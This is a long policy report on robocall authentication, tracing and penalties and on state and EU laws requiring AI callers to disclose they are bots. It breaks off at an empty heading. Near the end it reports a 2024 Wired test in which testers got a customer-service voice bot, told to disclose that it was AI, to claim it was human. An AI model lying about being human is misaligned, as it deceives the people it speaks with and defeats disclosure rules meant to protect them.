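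The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments* (2026) explain that this could spread if callers who already get an A by renting numbers invent business names to go with them. A bad reputation doesn't reliably stop a provider that helps them. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the call-blocking company YouMail identified calls in a scam about supposed Walmart purchases. SK Teleco signed more than 97% of those calls, and other companies kept carrying its traffic.

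Some phone companies also object. INCOMPAS (2026), one of their trade groups, calls STIR/SHAKEN a tool for networks, not a sign of trust for consumers, and says that tying names to A-level attestations would create a false sense of security. In 2023, INCOMPAS was among those who told the FCC that trusted names would help people spot fraud.

Supporters reply that the checkmark already misleads people and that a name would give them something to check. If a caller claims to be from the patient's bank but the screen shows an unfamiliar marketing company, the patient has a reason to hang up. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Summary of Caller Identification Further Notice* says that verified identity information could restore trust in the phone network.

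Which side is right depends partly on how people treat calls *without* a name. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 calls and fool 5% of the people they reach, or 50 people. After names come in, 100 of the calls carry a false name and fool 20%, or 20 people. The other 900 carry no name, and there are two possibilities:

- People have learned to distrust nameless calls, which now fool only 2%, or 18 people. The total falls to 38.
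- People treat nameless calls as they did before, so these still fool 5%, or 45 people. The total rises to 65.

These numbers are invented, but people can't sensibly distrust nameless calls until most honest callers have names. So many calls still arrive unsigned that the consumer groups have the better argument for now. But waiting would leave the bare checkmark in place, and their objection applies to the checkmark too. The FCC could prohibit the bare checkmark without encouraging phone companies to replace it with a name.

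Banks want customers to answer real fraud alerts and ignore impostors. In joint comments, the American Bankers Association and other trade groups asked the FCC to ensure that a caller has a legal right to the displayed number before its call gets an A-level attestation (ABA, 2026). That would make a checkmark more reliable, whether or not a name appears with it.

### Honest callers with bad labels

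A clinic might make 200 reminder calls in a morning, most of them lasting a few seconds because they reach voicemail. This pattern is much like a robocaller's. If the clinic's number gets a spam label, fewer patients answer and its calls become even shorter. Switching to a new number removes the label for a while, but frequent switching is also typical of robocallers.

Phone companies disagree with the FCC about where this cycle starts. In *Reply Comments Combatting Illegal Robocalls Through FCC Numbering Policies* (2026), the trade group INCOMPAS blames mislabeling on the receiving companies' analytics rather than on callers who change numbers. It wants the FCC to make those companies rely on authenticated Rich Call Data and be more open about how they label calls. INCOMPAS represents companies whose customers make these calls, so it has a reason to blame the receiving companies.

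INCOMPAS's complaint about money is harder to dismiss. It says that proprietary branding will entrench a system in which callers must pay to be recognized. TNS sells both the analytics that label calls and the branding that helps callers get answered. A supplier that sells both can profit from a problem its own software helps create, although this doesn't show that any supplier mislabels calls on purpose.

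Deaf callers risk bad labels for a different reason. In a video relay call, a Deaf person signs to an interpreter, who speaks to the person at the other end. The phone company that serves the relay service Convo planned to give such calls a C. In TransNexus's July 2026 data, robocalls were about five times as common among calls with a C as among calls with an A. A C doesn't block a call by itself, but software that learns from such data would count it against the caller. A Deaf patient's call to the clinic could then be labeled as likely spam or fail to get through.

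It isn't clear how many relay calls phone companies have mislabeled or blocked. The risk would grow if the FCC followed the National Consumer Law Center's advice and required companies to block more calls, including traffic of "unknown legality". Stricter blocking would stop more scams, but some of the calls blocked by mistake would come from people whose phone service can't get them a good attestation.

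### After someone answers

The clinic's phone company signs the token before anyone speaks, and the audio then travels separately from it. If the call passes to another speaker or a cloned voice takes over, the checkmark and the name remain valid. Pothapala and colleagues similarly point out that branded calling stops protecting people once they answer.

Google has proposed using generative AI on the phone to check what a caller says during the conversation for known scam patterns and show a warning on the screen. This could catch a scam from a properly signed number, but the software has to listen to private calls, and it can't confirm who is speaking.

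Detecting synthetic speech cannot replace authentication. In the system that Pothapala and colleagues propose, a speech detector can remove a "verified" mark but cannot grant one. They expect the detector to have a high error rate when an attacker can choose the voice generator.

### Authenticating the call through its sound

Another approach is to hide the proof in the audio itself, where older phone networks can carry it. In CallShield, which Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CALLSHIELD*, describe, a bank and its customer share a secret key in advance. When the bank calls, the two phones exchange four messages as faint changes to the sound of the speech:

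1. The bank's phone signals that it wants to authenticate.
2. The customer's phone sends a random number, called a challenge.
3. The bank's phone combines the challenge with the secret key and sends back the result.
4. The customer's phone does the same calculation and, if the results match, confirms that the caller has the key.

A recording of an earlier call won't work, because each call needs a response to a new challenge. Someone who has cloned a bank employee's voice can't produce the response without the key.

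The method is slow because the phones can send only 25 bits a second. Error correction lengthens the challenge and the response to 511 bits each, so each takes about 20 seconds to send.

The redundancy is necessary because phones often misread the hidden bits. On clean audio at the normal signal strength, the decoder got 92% of individual bits right but recovered only 67% of 16-bit messages without errors. With error correction, the whole exchange worked on the first try 86% of the time. Allowing up to three tries, with a stronger signal each time, raised this to 99.2%. When noise, echo or filtering affected a fifth of the audio, at least 95% of exchanges succeeded within three tries. The system never accepted a caller who lacked the key.

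These results come from recorded conversations sent through a simulated phone channel. Real mobile networks compress speech in ways that could remove more of the hidden signal than the simulation did. The exchange also took 63 seconds on average and 106 at most. A fraudster could persuade a customer to read out a security code before the check finished, so the customer would have to know to wait.

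The need for a shared key is a bigger limitation. A shared key can work for a bank and its customers, or for members of a family, if both sides have the software. It can't help a restaurant getting its first call from a diner's AI agent. The key also identifies the phone, not the speaker, so a bank employee, the bank's own AI agent and a cloned voice played through the bank's equipment would all pass.

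## Robocall rules, tracing and penalties

If the Columbus clinic uses an AI voice for its reminder calls, its phone company still signs them as before. But the clinic now has to follow the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls made with an artificial or prerecorded voice even when the displayed number is genuine.

### Consent, a name and a way to stop the calls

Except in an emergency, a caller who uses an artificial or prerecorded voice needs prior express consent to call a mobile phone. The consent must be in writing if the call contains advertising. Home landlines have less protection. Recorded advertising to a home landline needs written consent but other recorded calls don't, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026).

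The caller must also say at the start who is responsible for the call. This is the only part of American phone law described so far that gives the patient a name in every case, but nobody checks the name, so a fraudster can use a bank's name in a recording.

People can withdraw their consent in any reasonable way. The FCC decided in 2024 that one refusal should end all of a company's automated calls and texts, but it has postponed that rule until 31 January 2027. Until then, a patient who replies "stop" to a clinic's texts may keep getting its calls.

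Anyone who receives illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, and a court can raise that to as much as $1,500 (Fortune, 2024) if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. A company that makes 10,000 illegal calls therefore risks at least $5 million in damages.

The consent rule mostly doesn't cover calls to businesses, unless they answer on a mobile phone. A diner's AI agent can therefore call a restaurant's landline without permission. If the restaurant takes bookings on the owner's mobile, the agent apparently needs consent, though the owner may have given it by advertising the number. If Meta instead has a call center worker dial by hand and make the booking, the rules on artificial voices don't apply.

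### The ruling on AI voices

In February 2024, less than three weeks after the cloned Biden calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act. It had begun looking into AI calls the previous November, and 26 state attorneys general had urged it to act. AI calls remain legal if the caller follows the existing rules, though news reports called the ruling a ban. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Proposes New Rules for AI Generated Calls and Texts* lists the existing rules as consent, identification and a way to opt out.

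The ruling didn't require an AI caller to say that it is an AI, but the FCC proposed such a requirement in August 2024. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would make callers disclose the use of AI at the start of each call. When asking for consent, they would also have to tell people that they were agreeing to AI-generated calls. The FCC asked whether a special tone or an icon would work better than words. It also proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to talk on the phone.

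The main dispute was over what counts as an AI call. The FCC's definition covered any tool that uses "computational technology or other machine learning" to produce a voice or text for an outgoing call. Read literally, this could include a clinic's old text-to-speech system. The AAPC, which represents political consultants, called the rule overly broad and expensive for campaigns (AAPC, 2024). The privacy group EPIC supported disclosure but wanted the rule to focus on calls that hold a conversation or clone someone's voice, because those are the ones likely to deceive. EPIC's version seems better because if every automated reminder opened with an AI warning, people would learn to ignore it before they got a call where it mattered.

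The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed a bill, H.R. 1027, that would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human. The FCC has meanwhile considered loosening some of its other rules. Kelley Drye's *Look Who’s Calling* reports that in October 2025 the agency asked whether companies should be able to make people withdraw consent through a single method the company chooses.

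A Supreme Court decision has also made the 2024 ruling less secure. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unwanted faxes, raised the question of whether a trial court has to accept the FCC's interpretation of the Act, as NCLC explained before the decision. In June 2025 the Court held, six to three, that it doesn't, and that judges must interpret the law themselves while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

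A company sued over AI calls can now argue that its software's voice isn't "artificial". A judge would probably reject this for a fully synthetic voice, which fits the ordinary meaning of the word. It is harder to predict how courts would treat a live call in which software changes a salesperson's accent. Two judges could reach opposite conclusions, and the FCC could no longer settle the matter for both with a ruling.

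### The request to exempt political calls

Political campaigns need consent for recorded calls to mobile phones but not to landlines, as the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules* explains. On 31 August 2026 the conservative advocacy group Club for Growth asked the agency to drop the consent requirement for mobile phones. The exemption would cover noncommercial political calls from any caller, including calls with an AI-generated voice, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026).

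The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) reports that Club for Growth wanted to use AI to reach voters in more languages before the November midterms. The group argued that the consent rule "chills" political speech and that the FCC already exempts some calls about package deliveries. It proposed the limits that already apply to calls to landlines. A caller could make up to three calls to a number in 30 days and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep a do-not-call list.

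Consumer advocates thought the limits were too weak. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, pointed out that the three-call limit would apply separately to each campaign and political committee. If 15 of them had the same voter's number, that voter could get 45 calls in a month. Callers would also have ten days to honor a request to stop, so a voter who opted out on 25 October could still get calls on election day, 3 November.

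A more serious objection to the exemption concerns enforcement. In 2020, robocalls falsely warned people in largely Black areas that voting by mail could expose them to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined the two people responsible $5 million under the consumer protection act, which let it punish the calls without policing what they said about voting. Other laws against deceiving voters would remain, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Associated Press that the exemption could weaken a major deterrent (ABC News, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026).

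The comparison with package deliveries is weak, because people who have ordered something generally want to know when it will arrive. The free speech argument is better, since a volunteer can dial the same voters by hand without their consent. But volunteers are scarce and get tired, so they can't make as many calls as AI can.

The request was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the election. The FCC does not appear to have ruled on it since.

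### Tracing a call back to its source

Consent rules work only if someone can find the caller. To find callers, the FCC relies on the Industry Traceback Group, which the trade association USTelecom set up in 2015. The group picks examples of suspected illegal campaigns from complaints, phone companies' reports and requests from the authorities, rather than watching all calls.

If the teacher in Ohio reported a scam call, a traceback would go like this:

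1. The group enters the call in an online portal and contacts the teacher's phone company.
2. That company looks through its records and names the company that handed it the call.
3. The group asks the named company the same question, and so on back along the route.
4. The trail ends at the originating provider, or at a company that can't or won't answer.
5. The originating provider must investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls, if necessary by closing the account.

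FCC rules give each provider 24 hours to respond to a traceback request. The average traceback in 2024 had 4.9 hops, according to the Industry Traceback Group (2025), so it could take about five days if every provider used the full 24 hours. The group completed 5,014 American tracebacks that year, 3,606 for robocalls and 1,408 for live scam calls. Its total had passed 25,000 by mid-2025, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

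Americans received nearly 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024, according to NCLC (2025), or about 14.6 million for every robocall traceback. That ratio overstates the problem, because many of the calls were legal and tracing just one can expose a campaign of millions.

A signature can shorten the search because investigators can go straight from the teacher's phone company to the signer. On a five-company route, this could cut the search from five days to two.

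The shortcut often works, but not reliably, so investigators still need to check the route. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, which summarizes the traceback group's later findings, reports that the originating provider had signed the call in 65% of tracebacks. In about 1,000 cases, a company further along the route had given the call an A or a B. Starting with that company would still save some steps, but investigators would have to continue tracing from there. Some signers did not appear in the call's route at all. Someone else may have been using their certificates, or a company on the route may have given a false answer.

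The telecoms site Commsrisk accuses the FCC of presenting traceback as the purpose of call signing only after green checkmarks had failed to protect people. The accusation is partly unfair, because the FCC already listed finding culprits among the expected benefits in 2020. But it also listed spotting spoofed calls before they reached subscribers, and progress on that has been much slower.

### When tracing doesn't stop the calls

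In 2024, 69% of completed tracebacks ended with the provider warning or cutting off its customer, down from 84% the year before. The Industry Traceback Group combines the two outcomes, so it isn't clear how many callers got only a warning.

Some providers obstruct the process by saying they can't find the call in their records. Others are impostors using a name or web address much like a real phone company's. When a company names an impostor, the group now holds that company responsible, which gives the company a reason to check whom it does business with. In about 7% of completed tracebacks, the provider said that someone had hacked its customer's account and used it to make the calls.

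The country where a traceback ends is also uncertain, because providers report their own location. By those reports, about half of tracebacks ended abroad in 2020 but fewer than 10% did in 2025. Many foreign scammers appear to work through American companies, however, and the Congressional Research Service cites research that a large share of illegal robocalls, perhaps most, come from overseas.

ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analyzed, which suggests that shutting down a few companies could stop most of the traffic. But others may quickly replace them, since tracebacks turned up an average of 30 or more new providers a month in 2025.

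A phone provider can keep operating long after it is identified as a source of illegal calls. Other companies kept carrying SK Teleco's calls despite repeated tracebacks, and the FCC removed it 15 months after the end of the period in which YouMail had tracked its scam calls. The companies on the route learn from a traceback where an illegal call came from, but the traceback alone does not oblige them to refuse that provider's next call, and they earn money by accepting it.

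The FCC can move faster. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) describes how the agency notified a provider called Belthrough of suspected illegal traffic in September 2025 and ordered its removal the following March. But Belthrough kept transmitting suspected scam calls after the first notice, including some that impersonated banks and internet companies.

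### From a notice to a payment

The FCC can also fine the caller or the provider, but the money is a long way off when it announces the fine:

1. The FCC issues a notice of apparent liability, which proposes an amount, and the accused can respond.
2. If the response doesn't persuade the agency, it issues a forfeiture order.
3. The accused can pay and appeal, in which case judges review the FCC's factual findings deferentially and without a jury. The other option is to do nothing.
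4. If the accused doesn't pay, the FCC refers the case to the Justice Department, which has five years from the order to sue.
5. A federal court holds a new trial, with a jury if the accused wants one.
6. If the government wins, it still has to find the money.

The case against Steve Kramer, who was behind the Biden calls, has reached the fourth step at most. The FCC announced the proposed $6 million fine in May 2024, four months after the calls (*Commissioner Gomez Approves Enforcement and National Security Proposals*, 2024), and ordered it that September. The Justice Department therefore has until September 2029 to sue.

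On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court made clear in *FCC v. AT&T* that a forfeiture order doesn't oblige anyone to pay unless the government wins the new trial. The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over the sale of customers' location data. Both companies paid, then argued that the FCC had denied them their constitutional right to a jury. The Court ruled against them by eight votes to one because the orders hadn't obliged them to pay.

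Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that an order has little effect before trial. The FCC can't seize money, and an unpaid fine accrues no interest. At trial, it is "as if the Commission never found any facts at all". Kramer's refusal to pay the FCC is therefore not yet a breach of any legal duty, even though the $6 million order appears to require payment.

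The FCC also can't use an unpaid fine against someone in its other proceedings. To remove a provider that has ignored a fine, it apparently has to rely on what the provider did, not the debt.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) says more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a trial. It adds that litigation is expensive and that some companies will worry about their reputation. Those concerns matter to AT&T, but much less to a robocaller that can close one company and open another.

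The FCC was already collecting little of what it fined robocallers. *The Wall Street Journal* calculated in 2019 that the agency had fined them $208.4 million since 2015 and collected $6,790. In August 2023 the FCC imposed its largest robocall fine, nearly $300 million, on a group that had made more than five billion calls about car warranties. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government had collected none of the FCC's 2023 penalties by the end of that year. The Justice Department was actively pursuing two of nine cases that the FCC had referred to it since 2018. The department often can't find the people responsible, or has more urgent cases.

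The Justice Department did better in 2024, at least in the penalties it obtained. It won a $9.9 million penalty against an Idaho resident for thousands of spoofed calls. The Congressional Research Service describes this money as recovered, but winning a penalty in court doesn't mean it was paid. In another case, the department agreed to a $10 million penalty against a company that had helped make billions of illegal calls, then suspended it because the company couldn't pay.

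### Whether a fine deters

A fine should deter someone who cares only about money if the expected loss is greater than the profit. The expected loss depends on the size of the fine, the chance of being fined and the chance that the government collects the fine.

Suppose a robocall campaign makes a profit of $100,000, and its operator has a 5% chance of receiving a $6 million fine. On paper the expected loss is $300,000, three times the profit, so the campaign looks like a bad idea. But suppose also that the Justice Department pursues two cases in nine, wins all of them, and can find only $500,000 of the operator's money. The calculation becomes:

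```
0.05 × (2 / 9) × $500,000 = $5,556
```

The campaign is now very profitable. All the numbers are invented except the fine, which matches Kramer's, and the two in nine. The example is most useful for comparing possible changes:

| Change | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | $5,556 |
| The fine doubles to $12 million | $5,556 |
| The chance of a fine doubles to 10% | $11,111 |
| The Justice Department pursues every case | $25,000 |
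| It pursues every case, and the chance of a fine rises to 20% | $100,000 |

H.R. 1027, the bill that would require AI disclosure, would also increase some fines, but that would do little against callers who can't pay the current ones. Another bill, H.R. 6152, would make phone companies post a bond before they start business. That is more promising because the money would be available when the government won a case, although it would come from the provider rather than the caller. Congress could also let the FCC bring its own collection cases, so that they would no longer compete with the Justice Department's other work.

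The calculation leaves out prison, legal costs and the value of staying in business. An established company has more to lose than a single campaign's profit, which may be why Lingo agreed to pay a penalty and Kramer refused.

### Lawsuits and removal from the network

Private lawsuits avoid some of these delays because people can sue without waiting for the FCC or the Justice Department. Damages per call can also be far higher than government fines. A recipient can claim $500 for a call, while the record $300 million fine came to about six cents a call.

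But a person suing has to identify the caller and then collect the damages, and Kramer has said he won't pay the voters who won damages from him. Lawsuits work better against callers with an office and a bank account, including some who made an honest mistake.

Suppose a patient agrees to reminder calls and later gives up the phone number. The clinic may then call a stranger who never consented, and 1,000 such calls could cost the clinic $500,000. The FCC runs a database of reassigned numbers to prevent this, and a caller who checks it gets some protection from liability. The threat of lawsuits therefore encourages clinics to keep careful records, but it probably has little effect on someone abroad who pretends to be a bank.

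Unlike a fine, removing a provider from the network doesn't require anyone to collect money. In July 2022 the FCC told phone companies to stop carrying traffic from the group behind the car warranty robocalls, and by the agency's account those calls fell by 99%. The FCC fined the group a year later.

Removing a provider cuts off its honest customers along with the scammers, and the effect is often temporary because the owners can return under a new name and the callers can find another provider. If the FCC had removed Lingo after the election, it would not have affected Kramer. A mistaken removal is also harder to repair than a mistaken fine, because the accused can leave a fine unpaid until a court has heard the case.

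Removal is the most useful of the three against illegal campaigns that are still running, if it happens within days or weeks. Fines and lawsuits work better against companies that intend to stay in business, which probably include most operators of AI calling services.

### Robocall volumes

Robocalls have not clearly declined. They averaged 4.4 billion a month in 2024. In the first four months of 2025, they averaged about 4.7 billion a month, nearly 12% more than in the same months of 2024, according to TMCnet's *Robocalls Aren't Going Away* (2025). The Congressional Research Service reports 4.2 billion for April 2026, or about 13 calls per person, but monthly totals vary so much that one month is weak evidence of a trend. The lower figure of 2.56 billion a month for 2025 probably excludes reminders and other calls that people want.

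Some signs are more encouraging. The FCC received 906,622 complaints about robocalls from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* calls a significant decrease. Bercu (2025), who heads the Industry Traceback Group, told Congress that getting a spoofed call through to a consumer is "far harder" than before the TRACED Act. But the total number of robocalls could still be the same if callers have switched from spoofed numbers to rented ones, and complaints may have fallen partly because people stopped bothering to file them.

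The Congressional Research Service writes that call signing is credited with reducing spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls by about 11% between 2021 and 2022. That effect seems hard to isolate, because the Robocall Mitigation Database opened two months before the signing deadline, phone companies were improving their blocking software, and the FCC cut off the car warranty calls in mid-2022. The Congressional Research Service also says it is difficult to pinpoint how signing has affected the total number of robocalls.

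Callers also adapt. Robotexts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, and texts became the most common way for impostors to contact people. Some scammers may have moved to texting because calling got harder, in which case a fall in robocalls would overstate the benefit to the public. Others may have found that texts work better. Robocall counts also exclude live scam calls. The number of live scam calls that the traceback group investigated more than doubled in 2024, partly because the group was paying more attention to them.

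## Laws that make bots say they are bots

The FCC has not adopted its 2024 proposal to make AI callers disclose that they are AI, so in the United States a general duty to do so can only come from state law. California passed the first such law, the Bolstering Online Transparency Act (BOT Act), in September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. Legislators were mainly worried about automated accounts on social media when they passed it. The act is a poor fit for AI agents that phone people, and some later laws fit better.

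### The BOT Act, clause by clause

The act doesn't order every bot to identify itself. It bans one kind of deception and exempts anyone who discloses. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks the law only if all of these things are true:

- They use a bot to communicate with someone in California online.
- They intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
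- They do so in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
- Their aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The disclosure that protects them must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people that they are dealing with a bot.

The California Legislature's *California § 17940* (2018) defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". An account run by an employee with some help from AI is therefore not a bot. The act's definition of "person" includes corporations, so a company could argue that anything its software posts is the result of a person, the company itself. A court would probably reject that argument because the law would then cover almost nothing.

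The condition about content is a bigger obstacle for a prosecutor. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot claims to be human but describes a sofa accurately. On a plain reading, the shop has not broken the law, because the customer was not misled about the sofa. A prosecutor could argue that the claim to be human is also part of the content.

Lawyers have also disagreed about which websites the act covers. *AB 410* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill to widen the act, reproduces the act's text. The ban uses the word "online", which covers any public-facing website or app. The National Law Review reports that the act applies only to sites, apps and social networks with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but that figure is part of the definition of "online platform", a term the ban doesn't use.

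The term "online platform" matters for a different clause, which says the act imposes no duty on companies that provide such platforms. A social network therefore doesn't have to look for undisclosed bots among its users. American call signing, by contrast, puts most of the duties on the companies that carry the calls.

The BOT Act names no penalty, and ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), an article for trial lawyers, predicted that this would cause uncertainty. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) points to California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The BOT Act also gives deceived people no right to sue, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri, Who Are You* (2018) predicted that some would try to sue under the Unfair Competition Law to stop the bot or get their money back.

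### Two AI agents the act misses

Suppose a diner's AI agent phones a restaurant in San Diego to move a booking, and the host thinks the caller is a human assistant. The BOT Act doesn't apply, because a phone call is not an account on a public-facing website or app, and the diner isn't trying to sell anything or deceive the host about the booking.

Suppose a solar panel company's AI agent emails a thousand homeowners under a human name, answers their questions and promises a subsidy that doesn't exist. The company is lying to make a sale, but the act probably doesn't apply. AdExchanger's *California's Anti-Bot Law Raises The Stakes For The Use Of AI Influencers* reads "public-facing" as excluding services that only specific consumers can see, which likely leaves out spam email. The act would be even less likely to apply to phone calls. If the agent made the same promise in public replies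 on a social network, the company would be violating the act. Laws against fraud and false advertising cover the lie about the subsidy in all three cases, but they don't require the company to say that the agent is a bot.

California has an older rule for phone calls. Before an automatic dialing device plays a recorded message, a live person must introduce the call, name the business, ask whether the person called consents to hear the message, and say if the voice is artificial. As written, this is stricter than any bot disclosure law, because a human has to speak first. But the rule covers prerecorded messages, and a company could argue that an AI agent that composes its answers during the call isn't playing one.

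### Seven years without a known case

A search found no public enforcement actions under the BOT Act since it took effect in July 2019. This suggests that prosecutors have made little use of it, but the law may still have led some companies to label their chatbots to avoid enforcement. Prosecutors may also have sent private warnings or brought cases under broader laws instead.

The lack of cases is also weak evidence of how often people break the law. Unlike most people who get an illegal robocall, someone fooled by a bot doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

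Operators can also be hard to find. Online accounts have no equivalent of traceback, so a plaintiff may need a subpoena to learn who runs an anonymous account. Constitutional protection for anonymous speech limits those subpoenas. In *People v. Robots*, Stricke discusses these limits and explains how to bring cases under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of fraud. Stricke considers commercial cases the most likely to succeed and suggests that the act would be stronger with its own enforcement provision.

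Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming* describes a record jury verdict against a company over undisclosed bots under a different law, the Lanham Act, which is the federal law that lets companies sue over false advertising. The bots were in games that players believed were contests of skill. Skillz was a competitor with lawyers and could point to lost business, while a person who chats with a fake Megan has no lawyers or lost business.

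California's legislature considered fixing the BOT Act in 2025. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have covered any autonomous bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, whatever its purpose. The bot would have had to say it was a bot at first contact and answer truthfully if asked. The bill also named the public officials who could sue and set a penalty of $1,000 per violation, less than the $2,500 available under the Unfair Competition Law. It would still have defined a bot as an online account or application, so its effect on phone calls would have been doubtful. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

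### Disclosure laws that reach phone calls

The newer laws in Utah, Maine, California and the EU drop the requirement to prove intent to deceive, and all can apply to spoken conversations.

| Law | When disclosure is necessary | Covers phone calls | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOT Act, July 2019 | To avoid liability for deceiving people about a sale or a vote | Apparently not | Public prosecutors, under general consumer law | $2,500 per violation |
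| Utah, as amended May 2025 | If a consumer clearly asks, or at the start of high-risk professional services | Yes | Division of Consumer Protection | $2,500 per violation |
| Maine, 2025 | If a reasonable consumer might think the AI is human | Yes | The state, under general consumer law | Set by that law |
| California AB 1609, January 2027 | If a large company's customer is likely to think the AI is human | Yes | Public prosecutors only | $5,000, then $10,000 for each further violation |
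| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), August 2026 | Always, unless it is obvious that the person is dealing with AI | Yes | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The first version of Utah's law took effect in May 2024. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* explains that the legislature narrowed it a year later to focus on high-risk interactions. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), an ordinary business has to disclose its AI only if the consumer asks about it clearly and unambiguously. This is a small burden for businesses, but people are least likely to ask when the voice is most convincing.

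Utah has a stricter rule for licensed professionals, who must disclose their AI aloud at the start of a spoken conversation if it collects health, financial or biometric data, or gives advice that people may rely on for important decisions. Any business can also protect itself from enforcement by disclosing its AI at the start of the conversation and throughout.

Under the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes Title 10. Commerce and Trade § 1500-DD*, a business that uses AI in a way that might make a reasonable consumer believe they are dealing with a human must clearly tell them they are not. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) includes "aural communications" in its definition of a chatbot, so the definition covers a synthetic voice on the phone. According to Maine House Democrats' *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine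 consumers*, the consequence of breaking the law is a lawsuit by the state.

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) forbids companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. The disclosure that it is a chatbot must come in the medium the chatbot uses, so on a phone call the customer has to hear it. During business hours, the company must also try to connect anyone who asks for a human to one within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day.

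That right to reach a human was the bill's main purpose. A communications workers' union sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) opens by saying that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them". Opponents objected that the bill treated a free app, a paid subscription and an online marketplace alike. The final version exempts some services, including hospitals' communications about care, billing and appointments. If the Columbus clinic were part of a large California hospital, its AI reminder calls would probably be exempt.

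AB 1609 also rules out private lawsuits. California allows them under its law on companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a relationship with their users. That law includes a disclosure duty, and since 1 January 2026, people harmed by violations of the law have been able to sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus attorney's fees, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). That is closer to the robocall law's $500 per call, but it doesn't help someone who gets a sales call from an AI agent.

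### When the AI works for the customer

The newer state laws are written for cases where a business uses AI on a consumer. In the restaurant call, the consumer uses the AI and the host answers for a business. Utah's duty applies to suppliers and professionals, Maine's law protects consumers, and AB 1609 protects large companies' customers. None of them clearly requires the diner's agent to tell the host that it is an AI.

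Article 50 of the EU's AI Act protects anyone who deals directly with an AI system, including someone acting for a company. The duty to disclose falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, even if it is based outside the EU. If a diner in Lyon used an AI agent to call a restaurant, the agent's provider would have to design it so that the host learned it was an AI. The diner would have no duty to disclose.

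The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how an AI agent should identify itself on the phone. The agent should say at the beginning that it is an AI. A tone can reinforce the message but isn't enough by itself, and neither is a machine-readable mark that people can't perceive. Long or risky conversations may need reminders. If the person asks or seems confused, the agent must say again that it is an AI.

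Under the guidelines, AI agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. The host would then know that the caller is software and which diner it is calling for. But Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed they are dealing with AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and a company could argue in court that the Commission has added a duty that isn't in the law.

A provider doesn't have to disclose that its system is AI when this is obvious, but the Commission would limit this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". The duty also doesn't apply when a human does the talking with help from AI, so it doesn't cover the calls that Meta's call center workers place for Muse users.

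The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Some providers had until 2 December to comply with a separate rule on marking AI-generated content, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that this grace period did not cover the disclosure duty. Four months is too short to judge how well the authorities will enforce the duty.

### Whether people can hear the difference

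Disclosure matters more because people mostly can't recognize AI voices by ear. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners judged voices cloned from a particular person to be human almost as often as real voices, 58% of the time compared with 62%. They judged generic AI voices to be human 41% of the time.

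Both experiments used short recordings. A live call gives people more chances to notice a strange pause or ask an unexpected question. But synthetic voices have kept improving, and some developers deliberately add flaws. The Assembly committee describes a 2025 demonstration by the company Sesame in which the voice took breaths, chuckled, and stumbled over words before correcting itself.

Asking a caller whether it is a bot doesn't always get a true answer. In 2024, *Wired* tested a customer service bot from the company Bland AI in a mock call for a dermatology office. According to the committee, the bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but testers easily got it to claim that it was human. Such a lie would be a problem for a business in Utah, where the duty to disclose begins when the consumer asks.

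### What disclosure costs a seller

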